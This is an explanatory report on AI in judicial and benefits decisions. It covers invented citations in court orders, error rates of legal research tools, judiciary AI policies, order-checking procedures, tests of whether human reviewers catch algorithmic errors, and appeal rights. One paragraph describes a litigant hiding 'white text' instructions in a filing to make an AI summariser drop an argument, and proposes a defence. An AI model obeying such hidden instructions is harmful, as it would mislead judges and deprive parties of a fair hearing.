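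Wingate had told the Senate that the mistakes were not "errors in core legal reasoning". Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand* reports that one judge at the appeal hearing asked whether the court could be confident that the invented citations had not swayed the decision. The court cannot tell from the order itself, which does not show whether Wingate reached his conclusion before or after reading the false material. A record of who used the tool, when and for which passages might have helped.

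In both cases, lawyers for the other side found the errors. In a speech the Senate Judiciary Committee published as *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*, Grassley said he feared that the truth might never have emerged if the same thing had happened to someone without a lawyer. The number of withdrawn orders is therefore a poor guide to how often such errors occur. A court could get a better estimate by checking every citation in a random sample of its past orders.

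False material can also come from a party. The Daily Journal's *Commissioner, now judge, approved order with fake AI case citations* (2026) reports that, in a dispute over a dog, a San Diego family court commissioner approved an order containing invented cases. A California appeals court imposed a $5,000 fine on the lawyer who had repeatedly cited them, and warned that judges must verify authorities before signing. A ban on AI in the commissioner's office would not have prevented this, so courts need to check drafts wherever they come from.

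### How often legal research tools are wrong

In the best-known test, *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues put just over 200 questions to AI research tools from the main American legal publishers. Some questions contained a false premise, such as one asking why a judge had dissented in a case where she had not. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that did not support it. By that definition, Lexis+ AI hallucinated in 17% of its answers and Westlaw's tool in 33%. GPT-4, working without a legal database, did so in 43%.

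Those systems are long out of date, but the definition is still useful. A search to confirm that a cited case exists will easily catch an invented case, but it will miss a real case that does not support the point.

Later results were better. In October 2025 Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, compared ChatGPT and three specialised legal products with lawyers on 200 American legal research questions. The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. ChatGPT was about as accurate as the legal products but weaker at citing authoritative sources. The scores combine several qualities, so they are not comparable with the 17% and 33% in the earlier test. Neither Lexis nor Westlaw took part. The models available in late 2026 are considerably more capable than those tested, so a court could probably expect better results now.

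Even a very low error rate matters when an order contains many citations. If each citation has an independent chance *e* of being wrong, the chance that an order with *n* citations contains at least one error is

1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ.

If an order has 30 citations and the error rate is 1% per citation, the chance that the order contains at least one error is 26%. If a better tool cut the error rate to 0.1%, about 3% of orders would still contain an error. A court that issued 5,000 such orders a year would issue about 150 with errors.

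A court should therefore test the version it plans to use on the kind of work the court does. The test should cover recently overruled cases and points on which local law is unusual, and it should include questions that contain false premises or have no settled answer. Law clerks should answer the same questions without the tool to provide a baseline. The court should repeat the test when the supplier changes the model.

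### Models that decide the same cases as judges

Researchers and lawyers have also asked language models to decide whole cases. In 2024 Adam Unikowsky, a lawyer who argues before the US Supreme Court, gave Claude 3 Opus the written arguments in 37 of the Court's recent cases. The model reached the same result as the Court in 27 of them, or 73%. Always predicting a reversal would have done about as well, because the Court overturns the lower court's decision in roughly 70% of the cases it hears. Unikowsky often found the model's reasoning more persuasive when it disagreed with the Court, so agreement with judges is an imperfect measure of quality.

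A controlled experiment can show what influences a decision. In *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran repeated an earlier study of US federal judges, using GPT-4o to decide the same appeal in a war crimes case. Both studies varied whether the defendant was sympathetic, which was legally irrelevant, and whether precedent supported the conviction. The judges had responded to sympathy, with no detectable response to precedent. GPT-4o responded to precedent but not detectably to sympathy, and instructions meant to make it behave more like the judges did not change this.

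In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran used GPT-5 to repeat an experiment in which 61 federal judges had decided which state's law applied to a car accident. GPT-5 chose the legally correct answer every time, while the judges did so in 52% of cases.

People who value consistency will see this as a strong argument for using models, because a defendant should not lose an appeal for being hard to like. Others will reply that a judge sometimes departs from a rule because it produces an injustice its drafters did not foresee. The experiments cannot show whether the judges were doing that or had misread the law. Each experiment also used one basic dispute in several versions, so repeating it many times tests a model's consistency more than its ability across different cases. The participants worked from prepared documents and did not have to decide whether a witness was lying.

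A court considering whether to let a model propose outcomes can use the same method. It could take 200 closed cases, change one irrelevant detail in each, such as a party's name or which side's argument comes first, and count how often the proposed outcome changes. It should use cases decided after the model's training ended, since the model may otherwise have learned the real result. These tests would not settle whether a person should lose their home or liberty on a machine's recommendation, because that depends on legitimate authority as well as accuracy.

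### What judiciaries allow

Most judiciaries reserve decisions in cases for a judge. They differ more about which tasks a generative AI tool may help with and who must test it.

On 9 October 2026, the judiciary of England and Wales set out its approach in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which commits it to using AI "to support but not replace judicial decision-making", with strict safeguards and robust testing. *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (Rose, 2026) reports that judges must review and approve every output they use. The judiciary's pilots have examined how reliable the tools are and how much human checking they need. According to Scottish Legal News' *England*, a central steering group must assess legal, ethical and security issues before new products or uses can go ahead.

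Judges may use only approved tools, which must keep data in the UK and have no access to the web. This protects confidential material, but a tool that cannot look anything up may rely on old law unless it is connected to a legal database. That matters because the British government plans to use AI for more than summaries. In June 2026 Scottish Legal News reported plans to test it in the Crown Court, which hears serious criminal cases, for legal research and for identifying cases that are ready for trial. The judiciary's own guidance of October 2025 lists legal research among the tasks it does not recommend. One of its reasons, that judges should not rely on information they cannot verify, applies to any model. Its claim that public chatbots "do not produce convincing analysis or reasoning" is now outdated.

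| | What judges may use AI for | What they should not use it for | Testing and checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales (2026) | Supporting tasks, with approved tools | Deciding outcomes; replacing a judge's reasoning, discretion or assessment of evidence | Pilots and a steering group; the judge verifies every output |
| Quebec (2026) | Strictly descriptive summaries; some other supporting tasks | Legal reasoning, analysing facts, weighing evidence, drafting any part of the reasons | Users must be able to verify a summary against its source |
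| Canadian Judicial Council (2026) | Uses classed as appropriate, with particular care over high-risk ones | Uses classed as inappropriate | Courts should be ready to explain how they evaluated and approved their tools |
| US federal courts (interim, 2025) | Experiments, and tasks that each court may define | Core judicial functions, such as deciding cases | Users should independently verify all output |

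Quebec's four levels of court issued joint guidelines on generative AI on 4 September 2026, months after a newspaper reported that a Quebec judgment had cited cases that did not exist. According to CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026), the guidelines treat judging as the exclusive responsibility of judges. Dmitry Shniger, a Toronto lawyer, agrees with that principle but objects in Canadian Lawyer's *Quebec's judicial AI guidelines tell judges only what not to do* (2026) that the document mostly lists prohibitions. He points out that judges may not give a tool their notes, confidential material or unverified documents from the parties, and asks what remains. The courts say these restrictions exist because none of them yet has a secure, authorised tool.

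That justifies keeping confidential files away from commercial chatbots, but not Quebec's distinction between tasks. A judge may ask for a neutral summary but, Shniger argues, may not use AI to find inconsistencies, which is what it does best. Yet a reported inconsistency is easier to check than a summary. If a tool reports that a witness gave different dates on pages 12 and 87, the judge can open both pages in a minute, whereas checking whether a summary has left something out means reading everything.

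The Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees the country's federally appointed judges, took a more practical approach in its second set of guidelines, released on 20 October. The 2024 edition mainly warned of risks. *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines* (Mach, 2026) reports that the new edition encourages judges to use AI and gives examples of appropriate, high-risk and inappropriate uses. Individual judges will not usually need to disclose that they used a tool, but courts must be open about which tools they have and how they use them. Not disclosing AI use works for spelling and formatting but is less satisfactory for a summary or draft, because a litigant who does not know that AI produced it has no particular reason to look for invented evidence.

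UNESCO published international guidelines for courts in December 2025, with fifteen principles that include human oversight, transparency and the ability to audit a system. The guidelines are not binding, but countries without their own rules can use them as a starting point. In an earlier UNESCO survey of people working in justice systems in 96 countries, 44% had used AI tools for work and only 9% had received guidelines or training from their organisation.

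U.S. federal courts have interim guidance on AI, issued in July 2025, but no permanent national policy. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) called the guidance "temporary guideposts". A separate proposal, Evidence Rule 707, would regulate machine-generated opinions that a party submits without an expert witness, but it would not govern what judges do in chambers. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that work on rules for AI has stalled over the burden on lawyers, the speed of technical change and the difficulty of defining AI, and that officials are moving towards shelving the work. The difficulty of defining AI matters less for checking, since a court can require staff to verify every citation without mentioning AI.

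*An AI Playground for the Courts* (Daniel Ho and Olivia Martin, 2026) proposes a secure environment, controlled by the judiciary, where judges could test the most advanced models. This would answer part of Shniger's complaint, because judges could learn what a tool does well without risking a live case. Courts could also share results instead of each relying on a supplier's figures. The value of the environment would depend on how courts used it, since a judge who tries a model on three familiar cases may be impressed without learning its error rate.

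### Checking one draft order

The faults in the Neals and Wingate orders suggest a procedure for any draft. Someone other than its author should carry out the first four steps.

1. **Fix the version.** Save the draft under a number, so that the court publishes the same text that the checker examined.
2. **Open every authority.** Find each case or statute in an authoritative legal database. Confirm that it exists, that it is still good law, that the draft reports its result correctly and that the cited passage supports the point.
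3. **Match every quotation.** Compare it word for word with the source, including quotations from the parties and from the law in dispute.
4. **Trace every fact to the record.** Write the page number of the filing, exhibit or transcript beside each statement, and compare the names of the parties with the docket.
5. **Log the tool.** Record its name and version, who used it and when, the instructions and documents they gave it, and which passages it helped to produce.
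6. **Have the judge sign.** The judge reads the order and the checker's notes, and the clerk's office publishes only the signed version.

| Error in the 2025 orders | Step that should catch it |
|---|---|
| A case that did not exist | 2 |
| Cases with the wrong result | 2 |
| Invented quotations from a statute, court decisions and the defendants | 3 |
| Plaintiffs who were not in the case; declarations missing from the record | 4 |
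| An early draft published by mistake | 1 and 6 |

Checking an order with 30 authorities, 20 quotations and 60 statements of fact would take almost five hours if each authority took five minutes, each quotation one minute and each statement two minutes. Software can shorten the task by fetching the sources and highlighting mismatches. Both judges' chambers already used cite-checking tools that include AI, and clerks verified the results. The checker should not rely on asking the model that wrote the draft whether its citations are real, because the model may repeat its mistake.

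A court can measure how well its checkers do by occasionally having two of them check the same drafts separately. Suppose one finds 12 errors and the other finds 10, with 8 in common. The first checker found 8 of the second's 10, or 80%. If the first checker found about 80% of all the errors, there are about 15 in total. Together the two found 14, so about one probably remains. This estimate assumes that the second checker is equally likely to find an error whether or not the first found it. In practice both tend to miss the subtle errors, so the true total is probably higher.

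### Arguments that a summary leaves out

The procedure covers only what is in the draft, so it cannot reveal what is missing. Suppose a landlord asks a court to evict a tenant for unpaid rent. The tenant argues that she paid, and on page 40 of her filing she also argues that the landlord served the notice too late. A clerk uses AI to summarise the filings, and the summary mentions only the first argument. The clerk then drafts a decision that finds the rent was unpaid and orders the eviction. Every case cited in the draft is real, every quotation is exact and every fact has a page number, but nobody has considered the argument about late notice, which might have kept the tenant in her home.

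A party may cause the omission deliberately. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary warns judges about "white text", which a computer can read but a human reader cannot see. A landlord's lawyer could hide an instruction in a filing telling the tool to ignore any argument about notice. Converting each document to plain text before the tool reads it would make such instructions visible, but would not help with accidental omissions.

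To catch omissions from an AI summary, a person who has not seen the summary has to read each party's filings, list every argument and request, and find the paragraph of the draft that answers each one. If no paragraph does, the judge must decide whether the argument needs an answer. Courts could make this easier by asking each party for a one-page numbered list of issues, though people without lawyers may not know which of their points matter legally.

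This second check uses up much of the time the summary was meant to save. A court that reports the hours AI has saved should therefore subtract the hours its staff spend reading and checking. If the remaining saving is small, the tool may still be worth using alongside a full reading, to flag contradictions or an argument the judge has overlooked.

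## Testing whether human review changes the decision

Hospitals, insurers, platforms and courts often respond to doubts about an AI system by saying that a person makes the final decision. This helps only if that person would stop the system's mistakes, and a judge who reads only an AI summary of a case may not stop them. An assurance case should therefore treat "a person reviews every decision" as a claim that needs evidence.

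### Time, overrides and outcomes

The time a reviewer spends on each case is the easiest thing to measure. If it takes two minutes to open a patient's file and read the doctor's notes, a reviewer who averages ten seconds is not reading them. But a long review time doesn't prove that the review was careful, because the reviewer may have left the file open while doing something else.

The override rate is the share of the system's recommendations that reviewers reject. A rate of 1% could mean that the system is excellent or that the reviewers approve everything, so an evaluator also needs an independent estimate of how often the system is wrong. If the system is wrong in 10% of cases and reviewers override 1%, they correct at most a tenth of its mistakes.

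Some overrides will themselves be mistakes. In general,

errors after review = system's errors − correct overrides + mistaken overrides.

Human review can reduce or increase errors at the same override rate. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and reviewers override 60, or 6%. If 40 of those overrides are correct and 20 are mistaken, the number of errors falls from 100 to 80. If only 20 are correct and 40 are mistaken, it rises to 120.

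To tell these situations apart, experts have to judge a random sample of cases without seeing what the system recommended or what the reviewer decided. The organisation should also track what happens to people after the decision. For example, an insurer could count how many patients went back to hospital after it stopped paying for their nursing care, and compare cases in which reviewers followed the tool with similar cases in which they did not.

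### Planting known errors

A more direct test is to put cases with known errors into the reviewers' normal queue and count how many they catch. Airports do something similar when their X-ray software adds images of weapons to scans of passengers' bags.

Suppose an insurer takes 200 old files in which experts agree that the patient needed care, changes the names and attaches a recommendation to deny. It mixes them into a queue of 10,000 cases over several weeks. Reviewers know that the insurer runs such tests but not which files it planted, and the software intercepts their decisions on those files so that no real patient receives a letter. They catch 30 of the 200 errors, or 15%. The 95% range is approximately

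0.15 ± 1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 / 200) = 0.15 ± 0.05,

or about 10% to 20%. If the insurer's assurance case claimed that reviewers catch at least half of wrongful denials, this result would refute it. With 20 planted errors and three catches, the rate would still be 15%, but the range would run from about 3% to 38%. The formula also assumes that the catches are independent. If one conscientious reviewer made 20 of the 30, the real uncertainty is greater, and the insurer should report results for each reviewer.

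The test also needs cases in which the recommendation to deny is right, because a reviewer who rejected every recommendation would catch all the errors. Suppose the same reviewers override 24 of 200 correct recommendations, or 12%. They then reject wrong recommendations only three percentage points more often than correct ones, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Such reviewers are changing some decisions without being able to tell which ones are wrong.

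Planted errors should resemble the ones the system makes. A file that recommends denying a hip replacement to a patient with no hip problem would be too easy to catch. Past denials that an outside reviewer overturned are a better source of planted errors.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms after giving them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced did better when it was wrong, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to about 45%.

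### nH Predict and the length of nursing home stays

Reviewers may also have reasons to agree with a tool. The best-documented dispute about this concerns nH Predict, which estimates how long an older patient will need nursing home care after leaving hospital. The tool compares each patient with similar people in a database of six million and produces a target discharge date. Its maker, naviHealth, manages such care for insurers, and UnitedHealth Group bought the company in 2020.

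Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news site STAT, obtained internal documents setting performance goals for the case managers who follow patients' progress. In 2022 the goal was to keep stays within 3% of the days nH Predict projected, and in 2023 naviHealth narrowed it to less than 1%. The target applied to a case manager's patients as a group, so if the tool projected a total of 100 days for ten patients, their stays could total no more than 101 days.

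Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist whom naviHealth fired for missing her goals, told the reporters that most requests to extend a stay failed. Another case manager had 27 patients, and sometimes as many as 40, too many to process properly. Only three former employees gave interviews, so their accounts may not be typical. But the documents are strong evidence that the target existed.

UnitedHealth said naviHealth neither uses the tool to deny care nor rewards staff for doing so. It said doctors make the decisions to deny coverage, based on Medicare's criteria. NaviHealth said the 1% target was one of several measures, and that a manager who missed it would be asked why but not judged on that figure alone.

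UnitedHealth Group said in its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) that its roughly 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, can approve care but not deny it. According to the company, when a coordinator is unsure whether a patient still qualifies, one of about 122 doctors decides without relying on nH Predict. Coordinators do use the tool to help decide when to review whether a patient should stay.

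Even if all of this is true, the tool could affect who loses coverage. An early review date means a patient could be denied sooner, and a coordinator with a target to meet may refer a doubtful case to a doctor instead of approving more days. This could happen even if the doctor judges every referred case honestly. Planting errors in the doctors' queue would not reveal the tool's influence, because it occurs before a case reaches them.

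An insurer could test whether the tool affects coverage by hiding the prediction from a random half of its coordinators and giving them a fixed schedule of reviews. If the tool has no effect, the two halves should refer and deny similar shares of patients. Hospital readmissions would help show whether any extra days of coverage were useful.

There is also some evidence that a doctor relied on the tool directly. The tool predicted that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would be ready to leave after 16.6 days, and her insurer stopped paying on day 17. Records obtained by Ross and Herman show that a naviHealth doctor had cited the prediction two days before the denial. The case does not contradict UnitedHealth's account of its own plans, because it involved a different insurer and happened in 2019, before the takeover. But it shows why an assurer should read the doctors'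 notes as well as the company's policy.

### The lawsuit over nH Predict

In November 2023, the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) reports that Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle, and that UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation. His family then paid for his care for almost a year, until he died. The "90% error rate" that critics often quote comes from the complaint and refers only to denials that patients appealed, so it does not measure the AI tool's accuracy.

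In February 2025 the judge in *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but he let two contract claims continue. UnitedHealth's insurance documents had promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions, so the remaining question is whether the company kept that promise.

The families won access to much of the evidence an assurer would want. Under the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) of 9 March, UnitedHealth has to hand over documents about:

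- how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve and whether they designed it to replace doctors' decisions
- its policies on nursing home claims since January 2017, more than two years before it began using the tool
- the savings it expected from buying naviHealth
- the evaluation, pay and discipline of the coordinators and doctors who make recommendations about care
- the work of its internal AI Review Board

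It must also identify the staff involved in ending coverage for 300 members of the proposed class. It may withhold the tool's source code, data and rules, which the court did not consider relevant to the contract claims. This loss is limited, because the source code would show how the tool calculates a discharge date but not what happened to a coordinator who ignored that date.

UnitedHealth had 21 days to comply, but the *Order Granting Defendants' Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time* (2026) gave it more time. On 1 September the court let the company amend its defence on damages and gave the families until 14 October to name their expert witnesses, according to its *Scheduling Order* (2026). The court has expressly postponed ruling on whether nH Predict decides coverage.

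### Cigna's 1.2 seconds per claim

The insurer Cigna has a simpler system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". It compares the code for a test or treatment with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considers that procedure necessary. If the codes do not match, the claim goes to a doctor for denial.

ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had used the PxDx system to deny more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, or about 100 hours in total. Spending two minutes per claim would have taken 10,000 hours, the work of about 30 full-time doctors over the same two months. One former Cigna doctor described signing off 50 denials in ten seconds. Alan Muney, who helped create the system, told the reporters that claims it rejected were "not reviewed by a doc or nurse or anything like that".

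Cigna (2023) called the coverage a misrepresentation. According to Cigna, PxDx covers about 50 low-cost procedures and automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks. Cigna says the process matches codes without AI and runs after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of it, and that a doctor whose claim fails can resubmit it with a corrected code. Cigna also says its medical directors review the claims whose codes do not match and are available to discuss a decision with the patient's doctor.

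These points make the system less alarming, since a disputed blood test matters less than the loss of nursing care, but they do not explain what a doctor could review in 1.2 seconds. The 94% figure concerns the claims that no doctor needed to see. If nobody opened a person's file, it makes no difference to that person whether the software counts as AI.

Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, received a $350 bill for a vitamin D test that Cigna had rejected as not "medically necessary". The test had found a deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden had no previously documented deficiency, and Cigna paid only after an outside reviewer read his records and found the test justified.

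Cigna could defend a fixed rule for cheap tests as a sensible way to save money if there were a quick way to correct mistakes. But it should then tell patients that a rule rejected their claim, because a letter signed by a doctor implies that someone exercised medical judgement.

### How Medicare pays the WISeR contractors

Since 1 January 2026, the US government has run a similar experiment in traditional Medicare, which had rarely required doctors to get approval in advance. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) programme covers more than a dozen procedures in six states and is due to last until the end of 2031. Six private companies use AI and other software to review the requests for approval. The *WISeR Model Participant Guide*, published by the agency that runs Medicare (CMS), requires a clinician to confirm each finding that a request does not meet Medicare's criteria.

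The contractors earn a share of the money Medicare saves when they turn down a request. The calculation in CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* starts with what Medicare usually spends on the procedure in that region. CMS then subtracts the savings that earlier reviews would have achieved anyway, applies a payment rate and adjusts the result for the contractor's accuracy and speed.

For example, suppose a procedure usually costs Medicare $10,000 and CMS deducts 10% for earlier savings. If the contractor had a payment rate of 10% (an illustrative figure) and a perfect quality score, it would earn $900 for a denial and nothing for an approval.

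CMS has tried to discourage wrongful denials. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like and discuss it with a clinician. A contractor receives no payment if it approves a resubmission within 120 days, and it can lose a payment if an appeal succeeds. CMS also audits decisions and can reduce payments or remove a contractor.

Most of these safeguards work only if someone contests the denial. The clinician who should prevent wrongful denials works for the contractor that would profit from them. Suppose reviewing a resubmitted request costs the contractor $50. When it wrongly denies a request, it loses $50 if the doctor resubmits and earns $900 if the doctor gives up. Ignoring audits, the wrongful denial is profitable on average when the chance that the doctor gives up is above 50/950, or about 5%.

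Audits are the most important safeguard because they can find wrongful denials that nobody challenged. CMS could strengthen them by sending each contractor planted requests that clearly meet the criteria but have untidy paperwork. It could also pay the same fee for accurate approvals and accurate denials.

Tahir (2026) reports in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* that officials argue advance approval reduces fraud and contains costs, while doctors and patients have called the trial "horrendous". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for records about the programme. In *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, Cohen (2026) writes for the group that about 1,000 pages of these records show widespread delays and denials, and reports of harm to patients.

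A later release includes letters that CMS sent between January and March. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* that the agency confronted four of the six contractors over backlogs, missing paperwork or patterns of denials. Some of these may be problems that any new programme would have. The letters are evidence that CMS was monitoring the contractors, but complaints and backlogs cannot establish how often clinicians rejected the software's recommendations, or how often they were right to do so.

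### What judges did with risk scores

Reviewers at an insurer may agree with a tool too readily, but judges have often overridden one. A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. Judges were supposed to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money, unless they gave a reason for not doing so. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) examined more than a million criminal cases from before and after the change.

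Judges would have released about 90% of defendants without money bail at the first decision if they had followed the recommendations, but they released 29% this way. The law initially changed how judges set bail, but releases rose only slightly, and judges gradually returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and new offences also increased. In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, Albright (2019) found that Kentucky judges were more likely to override the recommended release for Black defendants than for similar white defendants. Overrides can therefore introduce a bias that a test of the score alone would miss.

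In 2002, Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing people convicted of nonviolent felonies. It was meant to identify the lowest-risk quarter of those who would otherwise go to jail or prison, so that judges could consider an alternative. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) compared sentences before and after the score was introduced. Judges gave shorter sentences to people with low scores and longer ones to people with high scores, but the researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time.

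This was partly because judges were lenient with young defendants, who had high scores since young people reoffend more often. If the only aim is to prevent crime, these overrides made the decisions worse. But many people think a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old who commits the same crime, and a judge who sentences on that basis has not made a prediction error. An evaluator has to decide what counts as a good outcome before counting which overrides led to better ones.

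Studies that compare the years before and after a law can confuse its effects with those of other changes. Researchers avoided this problem in Dane County, Wisconsin, by randomly deciding whether the judge at a defendant's first hearing would see the PSA score. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) analysed 1,891 cases and found that providing the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on defendants' behaviour. Weak evidence suggested that it made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men with high scores.

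In *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (2025), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues used the same trial to test whether the score made decisions more accurate. It did not improve the judge's choices about cash bail, and following the algorithm's recommendations without a judge would have produced worse ones. The trial covered one county and a small number of decision-makers, so the result may not hold elsewhere. Any court about to introduce a score could run the same kind of trial.

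### Does requiring a human make matters worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. He examined 41 policies and found that they assume people can do things that the evidence suggests they cannot, such as recognising when an algorithm is wrong. The requirement makes a bad tool look acceptable, so an agency can adopt software that it would never allow to act alone. When something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame the person who approved the decision.

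Before an agency used an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review and reject the proposal.

The main reply is that people often know relevant facts that the system lacks. A surgeon may know that a patient has developed an infection since the last blood test, and a nurse can see that a man cannot climb the stairs to his bedroom. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found support for this in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, a study of an American hotline for reports of child abuse. A technical fault had caused the hotline's software to show some incorrect risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The fault in effect created an unplanned version of a test with planted errors,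 and the staff did better than Green's argument would predict.

The hotline staff could compare the score with the caller's account, whereas a Cigna doctor who sees only a list of mismatched codes has no separate information for checking the software's conclusion. Human review is therefore most likely to work when reviewers have such information, enough time to use it and no reason to fear disagreeing. Green's criticism is persuasive where any of these conditions is missing.

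Reviewers also struggle to notice a fault that affects every case. A doctor can see that one patient is sicker than her score suggests, but not that the software generally underestimates how sick Black patients are. The doctors in the care management programme corrected only a small part of that bias. Reviewing individual cases cannot replace a test of what the score is built to predict.

### Where review is easiest to test

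Planted-error tests are easiest to run in content moderation. A platform can copy posts that experts have already classified, attach wrong recommendations to the copies and put them in the review queue without affecting the people who wrote the originals. Reviewing 200 copies at a minute each takes a little over three hours, so the platform could repeat the test every month in each language. As Meta replaces reviewers with language models, it could test the models on the same posts.

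Coverage review is almost as easy to test, because the reviewer works from documents that an insurer can copy and alter. Liver offers are harder to test because there are few of them, and a surgeon with 45 minutes to respond should not have to deal with a fake one. A hospital could give surgeons simulated offers during training, although they may be more careful in an exercise than when a real offer arrives at three in the morning.

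Human review is hardest to test in courts. Nobody should give a judge a false score for a real defendant, and a judge may decide an invented case differently, knowing that no one will go to jail. A court can ethically withhold an unproven score at random, as Dane County did. This tests whether the score changes decisions, but not whether judges would notice a wrong one. To test that, a court could recalculate a sample of past scores from the original records and check whether judges followed the scores that were wrong.

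## Giving reasons and a working appeal

Even a careful reviewer can judge only the facts in the file, and the person affected is often the first to notice that one of them is wrong. To contest a decision, that person needs to know that an AI system helped make it, which rule the organisation applied and which facts it relied on. They also need time to respond before the decision harms them, and a reviewer who can reverse it.

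The table compares three settings. Medicaid is the American public health insurance for people on low incomes, and it pays for some home care.

| | Home care (Medicaid in Arkansas) | Social media posts (EU) | Sentencing (Wisconsin) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of the system | A court ordered the state to refer to its method in letters about cuts | The platform must disclose any automated means it used | The defendant receives the same risk report as the judge |
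| Rule and facts | Reasons in plain terms, specific to the person's health | The rule, and the facts behind the decision | The answers that went into the score, but not their weights |
| Time | Ten days' warning; care should continue during a prompt appeal | Six months to complain, but the post usually stays down | Until the sentencing hearing, and then on appeal |
| Reviewer | A hearing officer, then the courts | Qualified staff, then an outside body that cannot bind the platform | A higher court, which gives the judge wide discretion |

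Liver allocation needs a different arrangement, because surgeons will have transplanted a disputed liver long before anyone could hear an appeal. Correcting a wrong test result or challenging the rule can affect only later offers. Patients therefore need to see their scores and the facts used to calculate them while they wait, as they could with the calculator that NHSBT's draft review recommended.

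### The Arkansas home-care algorithm

Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas used their own judgement to decide how many hours of home care a disabled or older person on Medicaid should receive. That January the state began using an algorithm, which sorted people into groups by their answers to a nurse's questions and gave each group a set number of hours. The state had a respectable reason, because federal officials, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services, had approved the programme on the understanding that it would use an objective tool. A uniform rule can also be easier to contest than a nurse's impression, as long as people can see the rule.

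Kevin De Liban, a lawyer for Arkansas residents whose care hours were cut, said that when people asked why, nurses told them the computer had decided. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts* (2016) reports that 47% of program participants lost hours. Ethel Jacobs, a 90-year-old with advanced dementia and a feeding tube, had her care reduced from 46 hours a week to 35. Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy and needs help to eat and dress, had received 56 hours before the cuts, according to *Challenging the Use of Algorithm driven Decision making in Benefits Determinations* (2020). He and six others represented by De Liban alleged in the Arkansas Supreme Court's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* that their hours had fallen by an average of 43%.

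The errors were discovered only because Jacobs sued. During her trial in October 2016, Brant Fries, the professor who invented the algorithm, found that the state's software had put her in a less severe category than it should have. The Markup (2020) reports that the software supplier had failed to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy, which reduced the hours of hundreds of people. Fries later estimated that the diabetes omission had disadvantaged about 19% of participants, although he regarded it as a choice between two versions of the algorithm rather than an error.

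In *Jacobs v. Gillespie* (2016), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas ruled for Jacobs on notice but against her claim that the programme lacked "ascertainable standards". The state could therefore keep the algorithm if it explained the results. According to the Eighth Circuit's later appeal ruling, *Elder v. Gillespie* (2022), the district judge required each letter to be "in plain and clear terms", explain why benefits were falling, refer to the method and be as specific as practicable about the person's health.

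A letter like that would help someone whose nurse had recorded the wrong answer. It would be less help to someone with cerebral palsy whose answers were all correct, because the error was in the code. To find that error, the person would also need the rules for sorting people into categories and someone able to apply them by hand, as Fries did in court.

In May 2018 a state judge barred Arkansas from using the algorithm because the state's public notice had not explained how significant the change was. The department adopted an emergency rule to keep using it, and the judge held the department in contempt. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reports that the state's supreme court overturned the contempt finding 5-2.

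Arkansas replaced the algorithm in 2019. According to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by lawyers who sued the state, the new system classified 30% of participants as ineligible for any care. Three people in the *Elder* case lost services for two to three months, although they had asked to keep them while they appealed. The department conceded this and called it a mistake. The Eighth Circuit let their lawsuit proceed and held that people on the programme have a "clearly established" right to adequate notice of a cut. Winning a case later does not make up for the help with tasks such as washing that a person missed in the meantime.

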